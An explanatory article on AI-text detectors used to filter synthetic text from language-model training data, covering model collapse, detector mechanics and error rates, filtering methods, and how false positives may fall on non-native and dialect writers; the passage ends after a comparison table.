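# AI-text detectors as filters for training data, and their errors on non-native and nonstandard English

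## Why remove machine-written text from training data?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates the probability that a language model, rather than a person, wrote a given text. Teachers run detectors on essays, and editors run them on manuscripts. Developers of language models collect enormous quantities of text from the web, and earlier models wrote a growing part of it. Developers can use detectors to find that part before a new model learns from it. But detectors also flag some texts that people wrote. Several studies find that these errors fall more often on people writing in a second language or in a dialect far from standard written English, but others find no such pattern.

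### Synthetic text on the web

A language model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It more readily writes phrases that are common in the corpus, because a phrase that occurs a million times affects those numbers far more than one that occurs a dozen times.

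Much of the text comes through Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes each scan as an open archive. The scans take in whatever is on the page, so they have picked up more and more synthetic text (text that a language model wrote) since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from scans between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest scan contained text that was synthetic or AI-edited (drafted by a person, then corrected or reworded by a language model). The figure was 32.8% for pages wholly in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. Since January 2025, the overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

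Nobody can look up whether a person or a machine wrote a web page, so these estimates come from detectors themselves. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors and corrected the counts for their mistakes. They estimated the rate of false alarms from pages published before 2022, where almost every flag must be an error, and the rate of misses from collections of known machine text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, used one of the same detectors, Open Pangram, and reported its flags without correcting for errors. The detector flagged 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release.

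The two estimates for the English-language web, Pew's 10% and the other team's 33%, are far apart for consecutive months. Missed text explains little of the gap. If Open Pangram catches about 72% of synthetic English pages, as it did on test collections, Pew's 10% becomes roughly 14%. The two teams probably also set the detector to different levels of strictness, since it flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT in Pew's run and 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the other team's run. So the share of English pages with synthetic text lies somewhere between a tenth and a third, and the estimate depends a good deal on how the user sets the detector.

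### Model collapse

The main scientific argument for removing synthetic text is model collapse, the loss of rare content and quality when models train repeatedly on synthetic text. Chance alone can start it. Suppose one sentence in a corpus of 1,000 contains a certain regional word, and a model learns from this corpus perfectly, so that it uses the word in one sentence out of 1,000 on average. If the model then writes 1,000 sentences to form the next model's corpus, the probability that none of them contains the word is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the next model gives the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. If the word survives, it can be lost the same way in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and 73% after five. For a word that began in ten sentences, the chance after five generations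 is only about 4%.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this idealized process ends with a single item repeated forever, and that an item's chance of being the survivor equals its share of the original corpus. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which rare content disappears, from late collapse, in which the model's output varies little and hardly resembles the original data. Real models have two sources of error besides chance. The network may be unable to represent the true pattern of the data, and training may settle on a poor approximation when a better one exists.

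Their language experiment, published in *Nature*, used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. The team trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation for every 64-token block. These continuations formed an artificial corpus as large as the original, and each new generation trained on the corpus written by the one before. When the team kept none of the original articles, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) rose from 20 to 28 on real Wikipedia text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the team kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

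The test was harsh, both because the main version discarded the human text and because the team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so avoids rare words. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran a similar loop with several ways of choosing words. For SmolLM2, a small open model, perplexity rose from 13.4 to 88.9 over nine generations under beam search, but only to 14.8 when the program drew each word at random according to the model's own probabilities. Another small model, GPT-2, did badly under both methods, so random sampling does not reliably prevent the decay, but much of the severe decay in such experiments comes from the set-up.

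### The dispute over how much is lost

Web archives do not vanish when a new model appears. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, built their reply on that fact. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation write a new collection of the same size. In one condition the new stories replaced the old ones. In the other they joined them, so that the corpus grew and the original stories stayed in it. Error on held-out stories climbed from generation to generation under replacement. Under accumulation it stayed level or fell. A larger corpus does not explain this, because models still got worse when the team replaced the data but let the synthetic corpus grow at the same pace. (TinyStories is itself the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the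 "human" text in this experiment was a stand-in.)

A simple mathematical model shows why error grows without limit under replacement but not under accumulation. In a chain of linear regressions where each model generates data for the next, every generation under replacement adds the same amount of new error, so the total after *n* generations grows in proportion to *n*. Under accumulation, the *i*-th generation's fresh data make up only 1/*i* of the corpus, and the squared error they add shrinks as 1/*i*². The total stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64.

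That bound concerns average error, which can stay steady while rare things disappear. In the same paper, image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces kept producing the major differences between people, such as gender, but stopped producing glasses and accessories.

Much of the disagreement since then has been about which of these losses to call model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the accumulation study, reviewed 28 papers in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* and found eight definitions of the term. Some define collapse as average error growing without limit, and others as rare data disappearing. They describe an experiment with image models in which error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not. Schaeffer and colleagues predict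 that models trained on the growing web will not fail catastrophically, but they do expect rare data to be lost. They say it is unclear how much will be lost and how fast, and add that subgroups often bear the harm.

Theorists have not settled on a rule for when collapse occurs. The most pessimistic result, from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues' *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), is that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. They proved it for regression, a far simpler task than writing, and Schaeffer and colleagues give more weight in their forecast to studies whose conditions resemble real training. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the human share of the corpus shrinks toward zero, but also gives artificial cases, outside the proof's assumptions, where collapse comes arbitrarily fast. *When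 Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) attributes collapse to unstable sources. It shows that a model can learn from synthetic text alone without collapsing, provided the model that wrote the text drew only on stable data. Even when accumulation prevents collapse, the final model can still be worse than one trained only on human data, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

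The most direct evidence on minority groups comes from *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), in which models were trained repeatedly on synthetic versions of short biographies. Disparities between demographic groups widened while perplexity, the usual measure of quality, was still improving, so a developer who tracked only perplexity would have missed the problem.

### Minority varieties of English as rare content

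A nonstandard dialect is a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary that differs from the standard written form. Examples are Singlish, spoken in Singapore, and African American English, which has constructions such as "He be driving" for a habitual action and "He at home" without a form of "to be". Such varieties are scarce in training corpora. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran a dialect classifier over a dozen open corpora. By its count, African American English made up at most 0.18% of the documents in any corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational material. Even these figures are too high. Three native speakers checked texts that the classifier had picked out of C4, a widely used web corpus, and found recognizable features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

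Shumailov and colleagues remark that improbable events are often the ones that matter to marginalized groups. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, applies this to dialects, arguing that repeated training on synthetic text would eliminate the infrequent words and regional constructions that often make a dialect distinctive. His paper is conceptual, with Arabic as its case, and Shumailov and colleagues worked with Wikipedia articles, so neither measured the loss of a dialect. A whole dialect is also unlikely to disappear by chance when the corpus is large. C4, for example, has some 280,000 documents that the classifier labels African American English, far too many for a sample to miss them all by bad luck. The rarer words and constructions within the variety are more likely to be lost.

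Synthetic text can also dilute a dialect's share of the training data, even without a chain of model generations. Zaghouani notes that language models tend to drift toward the prestige form of a language unless a user tells them otherwise. If a third of English pages were synthetic and none of them contained the dialect, its share of all pages would be a third lower than its share of human-written pages. Removing the synthetic pages would restore it. Protecting minority writing is therefore a reason to filter, at least if the filter removes the right pages.

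Earlier filters give some reason for doubt. The C4 dataset excludes every document that contained a word from a block list of objectionable terms. By Deas and colleagues' count, this removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of those classified as African American English. Most of the 16 automatic filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English. None of this involved AI-text detection, but it shows that a filter can disproportionately remove a dialect without having any rule about dialect.

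### What a detector does and how it errs

Accumulation works because human text stays in the corpus. Older writing can be identified as human by its date alone, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already hold data from before machine-written text became widespread. For text written since 2022, the date doesn't show whether a person wrote it, and words coined since then occur only in the part of the archive that mixes human and machine writing. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, give this as their reason for screening a corpus before training. Drayson and colleagues also start from text of unknown origin, and use a detector to make synthetic text less likely to enter the training set. Screening may not help, however. In a small trial, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from synthetic contamination, and they warn that screening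 risks removing more text than is actually synthetic.

A detector gives each text a score, higher the more likely the text is to be synthetic. Its user picks a threshold and treats every text above it as synthetic. Suppose that a user tries out a detector on 100 texts by people and 100 by language models, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human-written texts | 5 | 95 | false positive rate: 5% |
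| 100 synthetic texts | 80 | 20 | detection rate: 80% |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of synthetic texts that it flags. A higher threshold lowers both rates, so the user discards fewer human texts but keeps more synthetic ones.

The share of deletions that are mistakes depends on the mix of texts as well as on these two rates. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, 24% of them synthetic, the detector in the table would flag 1,920 synthetic texts and 380 human ones, so about one deletion in six would be a mistake. The errors can also fall more heavily on some writers than an overall rate shows. If ten of the 100 human texts were by people writing in a second language, and three of the five false flags were on those ten, the false positive rate would be 30% for second-language writers and about 2% for everyone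 else.

Users commonly set a detector's threshold by choosing a false positive rate. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, chose thresholds at which their detectors flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT, and then found that the detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles. The chosen rate holds only for text like the text used to set the threshold. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's English threshold to a 1% false positive rate on a standard test collection. On real pages from before 2022, the rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered by website, which suggests that page templates caused many of them, so the bilingual figure does not measure how the detector treats people who write in a second language,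 but it does show how much one group's rate can differ from the rate the user intended. Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same developer, flagged only 2 of 20,100 such older pages, so detectors can avoid errors on this scale.

A non-native writer is someone writing in a language learned after their first, which in research on detectors is nearly always English. Many speakers of nonstandard dialects, by contrast, have spoken English from birth, and there is reason to expect detectors to treat the two groups differently. Many detectors look for predictable text, because synthetic text tends to be predictable. Someone with a limited vocabulary in a second language may fall back on common words and safe constructions, which makes their text more predictable and could raise its score for being machine-written. A dialect speaker uses forms that are rare in training corpora and hard to predict,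 which could lower the score. Other detectors learn from labeled examples of human and synthetic text, and if those examples include little dialect, that could either raise or lower the scores of dialect writing.

A developer may filter out machine-written text partly to keep rare human writing in the corpus. A detector that flags second-language or dialect writing more often than standard prose would delete some of that rare writing, and the developer might never notice because the overall false positive rate could still be low.

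## How are detectors used to filter training data?

A detector scores texts, and the developer decides what to do with those that score high. A hard filter deletes every text above a threshold. Weighted resampling keeps all the texts but draws training texts from them at random, with lower odds for those the detector scored as probably synthetic. Batch scoring gives a single score to a group of documents, such as a website or a slice of a corpus, and the developer keeps or drops the whole group. If the detector mistakes a human-written text for a synthetic one (a false positive), a hard filter deletes the text, resampling makes it less likely to be drawn, and batch scoring keeps or drops it depending on the other documents in its group.

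### Hard filters

A hard filter takes very little work to build. Pangram's *AI detector for ML engineers & data scientists*, a sales page for the commercial detector, includes sample code for one that is about ten lines long. The code sends each document to the detector, gets back the fraction of the text attributed to AI, and keeps the document if that fraction is below 0.3. Because the filter keeps or discards whole documents, it would keep the synthetic passages in a page that scores 0.25 and discard the 65% of a page scoring 0.35 that the detector attributes to a person. Pangram also offers scores for individual tokens, which would let a developer remove only the synthetic passages.

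OpenAI used a cruder hard filter on speech data. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes training Whisper, a speech-recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web. Older speech-recognition programs had produced many of these transcripts, and the team did not want Whisper to learn those programs' habits, which they called "transcript-ese". They cited earlier research which found that mixing human and machine-made training data made translation systems significantly worse.

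Older transcription programs often left out exclamation marks, question marks and paragraph breaks, and some never wrote a comma, so the team's rules checked for these omissions. The team also considered a transcript entirely in capitals, or entirely in lower case, very unlikely to be a person's work. The rules missed some machine-made captions. The team found more of these after training a first version of the model, when it ranked the data sources by the model's error rate and by size and inspected them by hand.

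The precedent only partly applies to written text. Language models use commas and capitals correctly, so a filter for their output has to rely on subtler patterns, many of which also appear in people's writing. Radford and colleagues also had recordings, which web pages lack. Because a bad transcript doesn't match its audio, they could use a high error rate to find a bad source even when the text looked normal.

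### Weighted resampling

A hard filter treats a text just above the threshold the same as one that is almost certainly synthetic. Drayson and colleagues instead use the detector's score to weight each text. They needed a detector efficient enough to run on an entire training corpus, so they compared three models with fewer than 200 million parameters and chose ModernBERT, which classifies text but does not generate it. They trained it on MAGE, a collection of 154,078 human texts and 294,381 synthetic ones generated by 27 language models. The human texts cover ten kinds of writing, including news, reviews, stories and scientific prose.

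On new texts from the same sources as its training data, the detector reached an AUC (area under the curve) of .986. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen synthetic text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so .5 is chance. The team then tested the detector on 1,562 texts from sources it had not been trained on, made up of four kinds of human writing and synthetic text from GPT-4. The AUC fell to .943, and accuracy was .861, so the detector misclassified about one text in seven.

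Each draw picks a text with probability proportional to (1 − *q*)^*b*, where *q* is the detector's estimate of the probability that the text is synthetic and *b* is a number the developer sets. The program makes 1.5 times as many draws as there are texts in the pool. It returns each text to the pool after drawing it, so it can draw the same text more than once, up to a maximum of ten times.

Take *b* = 2 and two texts, one with *q* = 0.2 and the other with *q* = 0.6. Their weights are 0.8² = .64 and 0.4² = .16, so the program draws the less suspicious text four times as often. A larger exponent widens the gap:

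| Exponent *b* | Weight at *q* = 0.2 | Weight at *q* = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .80 | .40 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | .64 | .16 | 4 to 1 |
| 7.54 | .19 | .001 | about 186 to 1 |

The last row comes from Drayson and colleagues' own formula for *b*. Synthetic texts made up 71% of the detector's training examples, which biased its scores upward. The detector classified best when the team counted a text as synthetic only above *q* = 0.8674. To correct for the bias, they set *b* to 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is that threshold, which gives about 7.54.

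This correction seems to work in the wrong direction for texts with middling scores. At a threshold of 0.8674, a text with *q* = 0.6 counts as human. If the scores run too high, such a text should have better odds of selection than its score suggests, but any exponent above 1 gives it worse odds. Suppose half the pool is human, the synthetic texts all score close to 1, and nearly all the human texts score 0.2. A human text that scores 0.2 then enters the training set three times on average. One that scores 0.6 enters 0.75 times on average if *b* is 2, but only 0.016 times if *b* is 7.54, which gives it about a 1 in 60 chance of appearing at all. Resampling with that exponent is close to a hard filter, and stricter than filtering at the detector's best threshold.

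The method protected the models from decay. Drayson and colleagues ran their training loop again with human text in every round's pool, and compared the resampled pool with the unfiltered one. The perplexities below, where lower is better, come from a mixture in which a third of the pool was human text after several generations of synthetic text had built up. The labels in brackets show how each model sampled tokens: from its full probability distribution, from the 50 most likely tokens, or with extra weight on likely tokens.

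| Model | Start | Ninth generation, unfiltered | Ninth generation, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full random) | 29.26 | 31.82 | 29.74 |
| GPT-2 (50 likeliest) | 29.2 | 31.33 | 29.47 |
| SmolLM2 (tilted) | 13.36 | 13.95 | 13.62 |
| SmolLM2 (50 likeliest) | 13.36 | 14.00 | 13.51 |

Resampling gave lower final perplexity in all twelve combinations of model, word choice and mixture that the team tested. The improvement was 26% in one case and between 1.5% and 7.4% in the rest. Results on other measures were mixed. Resampling made SmolLM2's output 6% to 20% more varied, but in two of the three runs with tilted sampling it also made the output less similar to human text, by 10% and 13% on a standard measure.

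Drayson and colleagues also compared their resampling method with a perfect detector, which they simulated by removing every synthetic text. When the pool was half human and half synthetic, resampling did better than the perfect detector. They conclude that well-chosen synthetic text has value of its own. The amount of training may also explain the result. From a half-human pool, their program draws three times as many texts as there are human ones, and each model makes one pass through its training set. If the perfect-detector model saw each human text once, the resampled model had about three times as much training. It also had 1.5 times as much as the unfiltered model, which may account for some of the gains in the table.

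All model training and testing used WikiText-2, a set of English Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated Good or Featured. These articles are written in edited, standard English. The experiment supports resampling as a defense against model collapse in small models, but it can't show how the method affects minority writing, because neither the pool nor the test set contained learners' essays or posts in African American English.

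### Scoring whole batches

A detector can classify a group of documents more accurately than a single one. In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) classified whole websites using Binoculars, an open detector that compares how predictable a text is to two closely related language models. They scored 15 pages of prose from each site, then used a simple classifier to label the site based on the spread of the scores. With one page per site, the method wrongly flagged 0.70% of human sites and missed 15.2% of synthetic ones. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. The human sites came from a 2014 web archive, and they made the synthetic ones by having language models rewrite the pages of such sites from short descriptions. The team wanted to measure the web, but a developer could use the same method to drop whole sites from a training corpus.

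Pooling results across a site's pages cancels out random errors, but not errors that all the pages share. One site the method wrongly flagged hosts the text of the Bible, which appears so often in language models' training data that it is highly predictable to them. A site written by one person or for one community could also be wrongly flagged if the detector consistently misclassifies that style of writing.

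A simplified version of the method shows how far this can go. Suppose that a filter removes a site when the detector flags at least eight of its 15 pages, and that the detector errs on each page independently:

| False positive rate per page | Chance that the filter removes a human-written site |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 2 in 10 million |
| 30% | 5% |
| 60% | 79% |

Pooling the detector's results across a writer's 15 pages almost completely protects writers whose pages it occasionally misclassifies. But if the detector misclassifies most of a writer's pages, pooling causes the filter to remove all 15, including those the detector had classified correctly.

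Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry specifically for training data. It scores a corpus, or a shard (a slice of one), by means of three statistics:

- Lexical diversity is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat and the dog sat on the rug" has 13 words, eight of them different, so its diversity is 8/13, or .62. Synthetic text tends to repeat a narrower vocabulary.
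- The second statistic concerns rare phrases. Human writing contains a long tail of word sequences that occur only once or twice, and training on synthetic text tends to cut this tail short.
- The third is disagreement among models. Three small language models each measure how predictable a document is. Their results tend to be closer together for synthetic text than for human text.

The program averages each statistic over the documents in a shard, leaving out the most extreme values. It then measures how far the shard lies from a reference sample of text written before language models were common, using the Mahalanobis distance, √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)), where *f* is the shard's three statistics, *μ* is their averages in the reference sample, and *Σ* describes how they vary together. If the three statistics were uncorrelated, this would be the ordinary straight-line distance, measured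 in standard deviations. A shard 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations below the reference averages would then score √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

A shard equally far *above* the averages would also score 3, because squaring removes the sign. Synthetic text should lower all three statistics, but the score rises for any text unlike the reference sample. A shard full of dialect writing, with unusually many words and phrases that standard prose lacks, could therefore score as high as a shard of repetitive machine text.

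The threshold is chosen to meet a target false-positive rate. Myakala and colleagues tested a 5% target on kinds of human writing that are naturally repetitive, each with its own reference sample. When they set the threshold from the 15 documents in the reference sample, the program flagged 21.1% of clean legal and clinical documents and 7.8% of source code. When they instead set it by repeated sampling from 100 separate documents, the rates fell to 4.4% and 6.7%. However, the legal and clinical documents were templates written for the test, the code came from the project itself, and the test replaced the three language models with a simpler statistic. The results are good evidence that the second method of setting a threshold works, but weak evidence about real contracts and medical notes.

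Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test learner English, and they note that errors on such writing would affect groups already scarce in training corpora. A learner who knows fewer words will tend to repeat them, which lowers lexical diversity just as synthetic text does. The other two statistics could in principle offset this, but lexical diversity was the best single signal in the team's trial. Across 36 small test corpora, its rank correlation with the true share of synthetic text was .97, compared with .93 for the combined score. The synthetic text in that trial consisted of crude, repetitive templates, which a measure of vocabulary catches easily. A developer who relied on this result might favor the statistic most likely to mistake learners' writing for synthetic text.

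The effect on learner English would depend largely on how the developer divides the corpus. Five learner essays among a hundred other documents would hardly change a shard's average, and the program might exclude them as outliers. If each website is its own shard, a forum for English learners would stand out for its low diversity. A separate reference sample for learner English would help, as one did for legal text, but the developer would need learner writing known to be human and would have to know which shards to compare with it.

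SynthSentry removes the highest-scoring shards until the corpus's score falls below the threshold. To test how this affects a model, Myakala and colleagues put eight invented facts into a tiny corpus that was 70% synthetic, split it into 37 shards, and trained a small model on what remained after each round of pruning. The synthetic text came from handwritten templates in one version and from a language model in the other. The model recalled eight facts in the first version and seven in the second, both before pruning and with up to 60% of the shards removed. At 75%, recall dropped to six and five facts respectively, because the program had few synthetic shards left and was deleting the documents that stated the facts.

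The synthetic text had thus done no measurable harm for pruning to undo. The team attributes this to the trial's design, in which the model saw so few documents so many times that it could memorize the facts regardless of what surrounded them. The trial provides little evidence about the benefits of filtering, but it does illustrate a drawback. Pruning more than the true synthetic share removes human text, and developers do not know that share. For English web pages, estimates range from a tenth to a third.

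### What developers disclose

Several companies sell detection to model builders. Pangram offers to filter web text and to check whether the people developers pay to write or rate example answers have used a chatbot. Copyleaks' *Safeguard Your AI Model Training Data* offers to find synthetic text and computer code in training sets so that developers can remove it. GPTZero's *Don’t Train Your Models on Bad Data* makes a similar offer and quotes a product manager at an unnamed data-labeling company, who says the company blocks every submission that GPTZero flags. If the testimonial is accurate, this is a hard filter in commercial use, but it screens the work of paid contributors rather than a web corpus. A contributor whose work is wrongly flagged also loses the submission, and perhaps the pay for it.

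The clearest documented case in a recent technical report involves images rather than text. The developers of the image model described in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) ran their own detector over their training images and removed those it identified as AI-generated. This step and the removal of duplicates cut the collection from about 5 billion images to 3 billion, but the report does not give separate figures for each. The developers kept images with other flaws, such as watermarks and blurry faces, and described the flaws in the accompanying text.

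Reports on text models describe their filters in some detail, but AI-text detectors are hard to find among them, and none of the filters described below is one. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open English-language model, describes web filters that check web addresses for banned words, remove very short, very long or repetitive documents, and test whether the text is in English. These steps reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, describes a quality classifier trained on human-labeled examples, a topic classifier and the removal of duplicates. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model, describes filters for language, meaningless text and profanity.

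Researchers propose AI-text detectors as filters for text training corpora, and vendors sell them for this purpose, but there is little public documentation of developers using them this way. Companies that publish little about their data could be running detectors in private, and a quality classifier may remove some synthetic text even if its developers didn't intend that.

Cost may be one reason. He, Govindan and colleagues spent about $300 classifying 100,000 sites with Binoculars and estimated that Pangram would have cost over $100,000. At 15 pages per site, that is about 0.02 cents a page for Binoculars and 7 cents for Pangram. At those rates, classifying the 38.7 billion documents left in *Olmo 3* after the first filters would cost about $8 million with Binoculars and more than $2.5 billion with Pangram. A large customer would negotiate a discount and pay less after removing duplicates,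 but a gap of more than 300 to 1 is hard to close. SynthSentry also needs a lot of computing time. Its three language models took between 155 and 294 days to score a billion tokens on one ordinary processor core, although Myakala and colleagues did not try graphics processors, which would be faster.

Binoculars, the cheaper detector, also fails on recent text. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI system in September 2026, He, Govindan and colleagues generated 67 sites with the new version, and their Binoculars-based method missed all of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. With Pangram in place of Binoculars, the method caught all 67 Wix sites. On a mixed sample of 1,320 pages, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014, Pangram made no mistakes, while Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5% of the pages at any threshold.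 A developer who filtered with Binoculars today would let much of the newest synthetic text through and still discard some human writing.

There are fewer detectors to choose from for languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues did not run Binoculars on pages without English because it had caught only about 15% of the synthetic text in a multilingual test. Binoculars would therefore be of little use for filtering Polish or German corpora.

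Many developers also want synthetic text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a method of producing it for training, and reports that a model with 8 billion parameters learned as much from 23.2 billion tokens of this data as from 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a widely used open corpus. In *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small mathematical model, synthetic rewrites of web pages make up about 40% of the filtered web data. These developers choose the model that writes the text and the source material it uses, which they can't do for synthetic pages already in a crawl. A detector flags signs of machine writing regardless of how useful the text is, so a developer would have to run it on the crawl before adding any rewrites to avoid flagging those too.

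A simpler safeguard is to select documents by date. Most of the other web documents in *Limite 1B* predate 2025, which excludes the period with the most synthetic text but not the first two years after ChatGPT's release. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) used a pool of text from before 2023 and found that filters of any kind matter less as developers use more computing power for training. By its projections, raw Common Crawl text would eventually overtake the filtered versions, but this could take up to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The pool probably contained little synthetic text, so the finding may not hold for the web of 2026.

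Some corpora already pass through filters whose effects are similar to a detector's. *Fanar* (2025) describes an Arabic model whose last round of training left out low-perplexity documents because the model had little left to learn from them. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open English-language corpus, excludes documents whose words are extremely improbable, to catch errors from scanned pages. Neither filter was meant to find synthetic text. But the Arabic filter removes highly predictable writing, as many detectors would, and the English one could remove the writing of a person whose spelling departs far enough from the standard.

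## How does a detector mistake a person for a machine?

The Arabic and English corpora just described leave out documents that are too predictable or too improbable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which many AI-text detectors also start from.

### Perplexity

For a text of *n* tokens to which a language model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the tokens before it:

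perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence the probabilities .5, .25, .5 and .25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. The model's average uncertainty about each word is the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely words. A sentence with the probabilities .5, .05, .2 and .02 has a perplexity of 10. Researchers often report the natural logarithm instead, which is 1.04 for the first sentence and 2.30 for the second.

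Synthetic text usually has low perplexity, because the model that wrote it mostly picked likely words, and those words are usually likely under other language models too. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared synthetic and human text in Czech using a small Llama model. Log-perplexity averaged 2.14 (a perplexity of about 8) for text by GPT-4o and 3.30 (about 27) for the newspapers, magazines and books it was imitating.

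The simplest detectors flag a text when its perplexity is low, or when a related measure is, such as log-rank, which uses each word's position in the model's list of candidates. But one kind of human writing can differ from another almost as much as human writing differs from synthetic text. In the same Czech measurements, human-written Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40, and thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between 2.14 and 3.30 would flag about 85% of each group.

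### Allowing for how predictable a text should be

Detectors that rely on perplexity also miss synthetic text on odd subjects. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), after a paragraph they had GPT-4 write about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The paragraph is unsurprising given the request, but a detector scores it without the request, so the pairing of "capybara" and "astrophysics" is surprising. Its log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average even for human writing.

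Binoculars divides a text's log-perplexity by a baseline called cross-perplexity. To calculate the baseline, a second, closely related model predicts the next token at every position, and the program measures how surprising those predictions are to the first model. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low if the words are the ones a model would have chosen. Scores below the threshold of 0.901 were classed as synthetic, so the detector correctly flagged the capybara paragraph, which scored 0.73. A legal form could have a much lower perplexity and still pass as human if its baseline was equally low.

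*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar correction using alternatives to each word. It draws thousands of substitutes for every token from a model's predictions and calculates the average and spread of their log-probabilities. The score is the log-probability of the actual text minus that average, divided by the spread. Machine-written passages typically score around 3 and human ones around 0.

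Two word choices illustrate what the subtraction does. In both, the writer picks the word the model rates most probable. In the first, that word has a probability of .9 and the only alternative has .1. In the second, it has .6 and the two alternatives have .3 and .1.

| | Log-probability of the favorite | Average for words drawn at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates at .9 and .1 | −0.11 | −0.33 | 0.22 |
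| Candidates at .6, .3 and .1 | −0.51 | −0.90 | 0.39 |

The first word looks more machine-written by raw log-probability, but almost anyone would have written it. After the correction, the second word looks more machine-written, because the writer had more real alternatives there and still chose the one the model rated most likely.

The correction does not help with text that language models have memorized. Hans and colleagues tried Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and it flagged three as machine-written, including the US Constitution. They note that this may suit someone looking for plagiarism but not someone removing synthetic text from a training corpus.

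### The likelihood ratio

Both corrections approximate a test that statisticians have known since the 1930s. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, show that the best possible score for a text is

p(text | AI) / p(text | human)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a language model would produce the text, divided by the probability that a person would. At any given false positive rate, no other score catches more synthetic text.

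Suppose a model would write a certain formal sentence 8 times in a million, and people would write it equally often. The ratio of the model's rate to the human rate is 1, so the sentence is no evidence either way. For another sentence, the model's rate is 2 in a million and the human rate is 0.1 in a million. That ratio is 20, which is strong evidence of a machine. A detector that uses only the model's rate wrongly ranks the first sentence as more machine-like than the second, and it penalizes any human prose that happens to be predictable.

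Nobody can calculate the bottom half exactly, because that would require a complete account of what people write. Koike and colleagues explain that Binoculars uses its second model as a substitute, and Fast-DetectGPT uses its alternative words.

In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) tested how much the missing denominator matters. The figures below give the chance that a score ranks a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal human one, so .5 would mean that neither kind tends to rank higher.

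| Score | Chance that the formal text looks more machine-like |
|---|---|
| Log-rank | .907 |
| Share of words that were the model's first choice | .870 |
| Log-probability | .675 |
| Binoculars | .454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | .328 |

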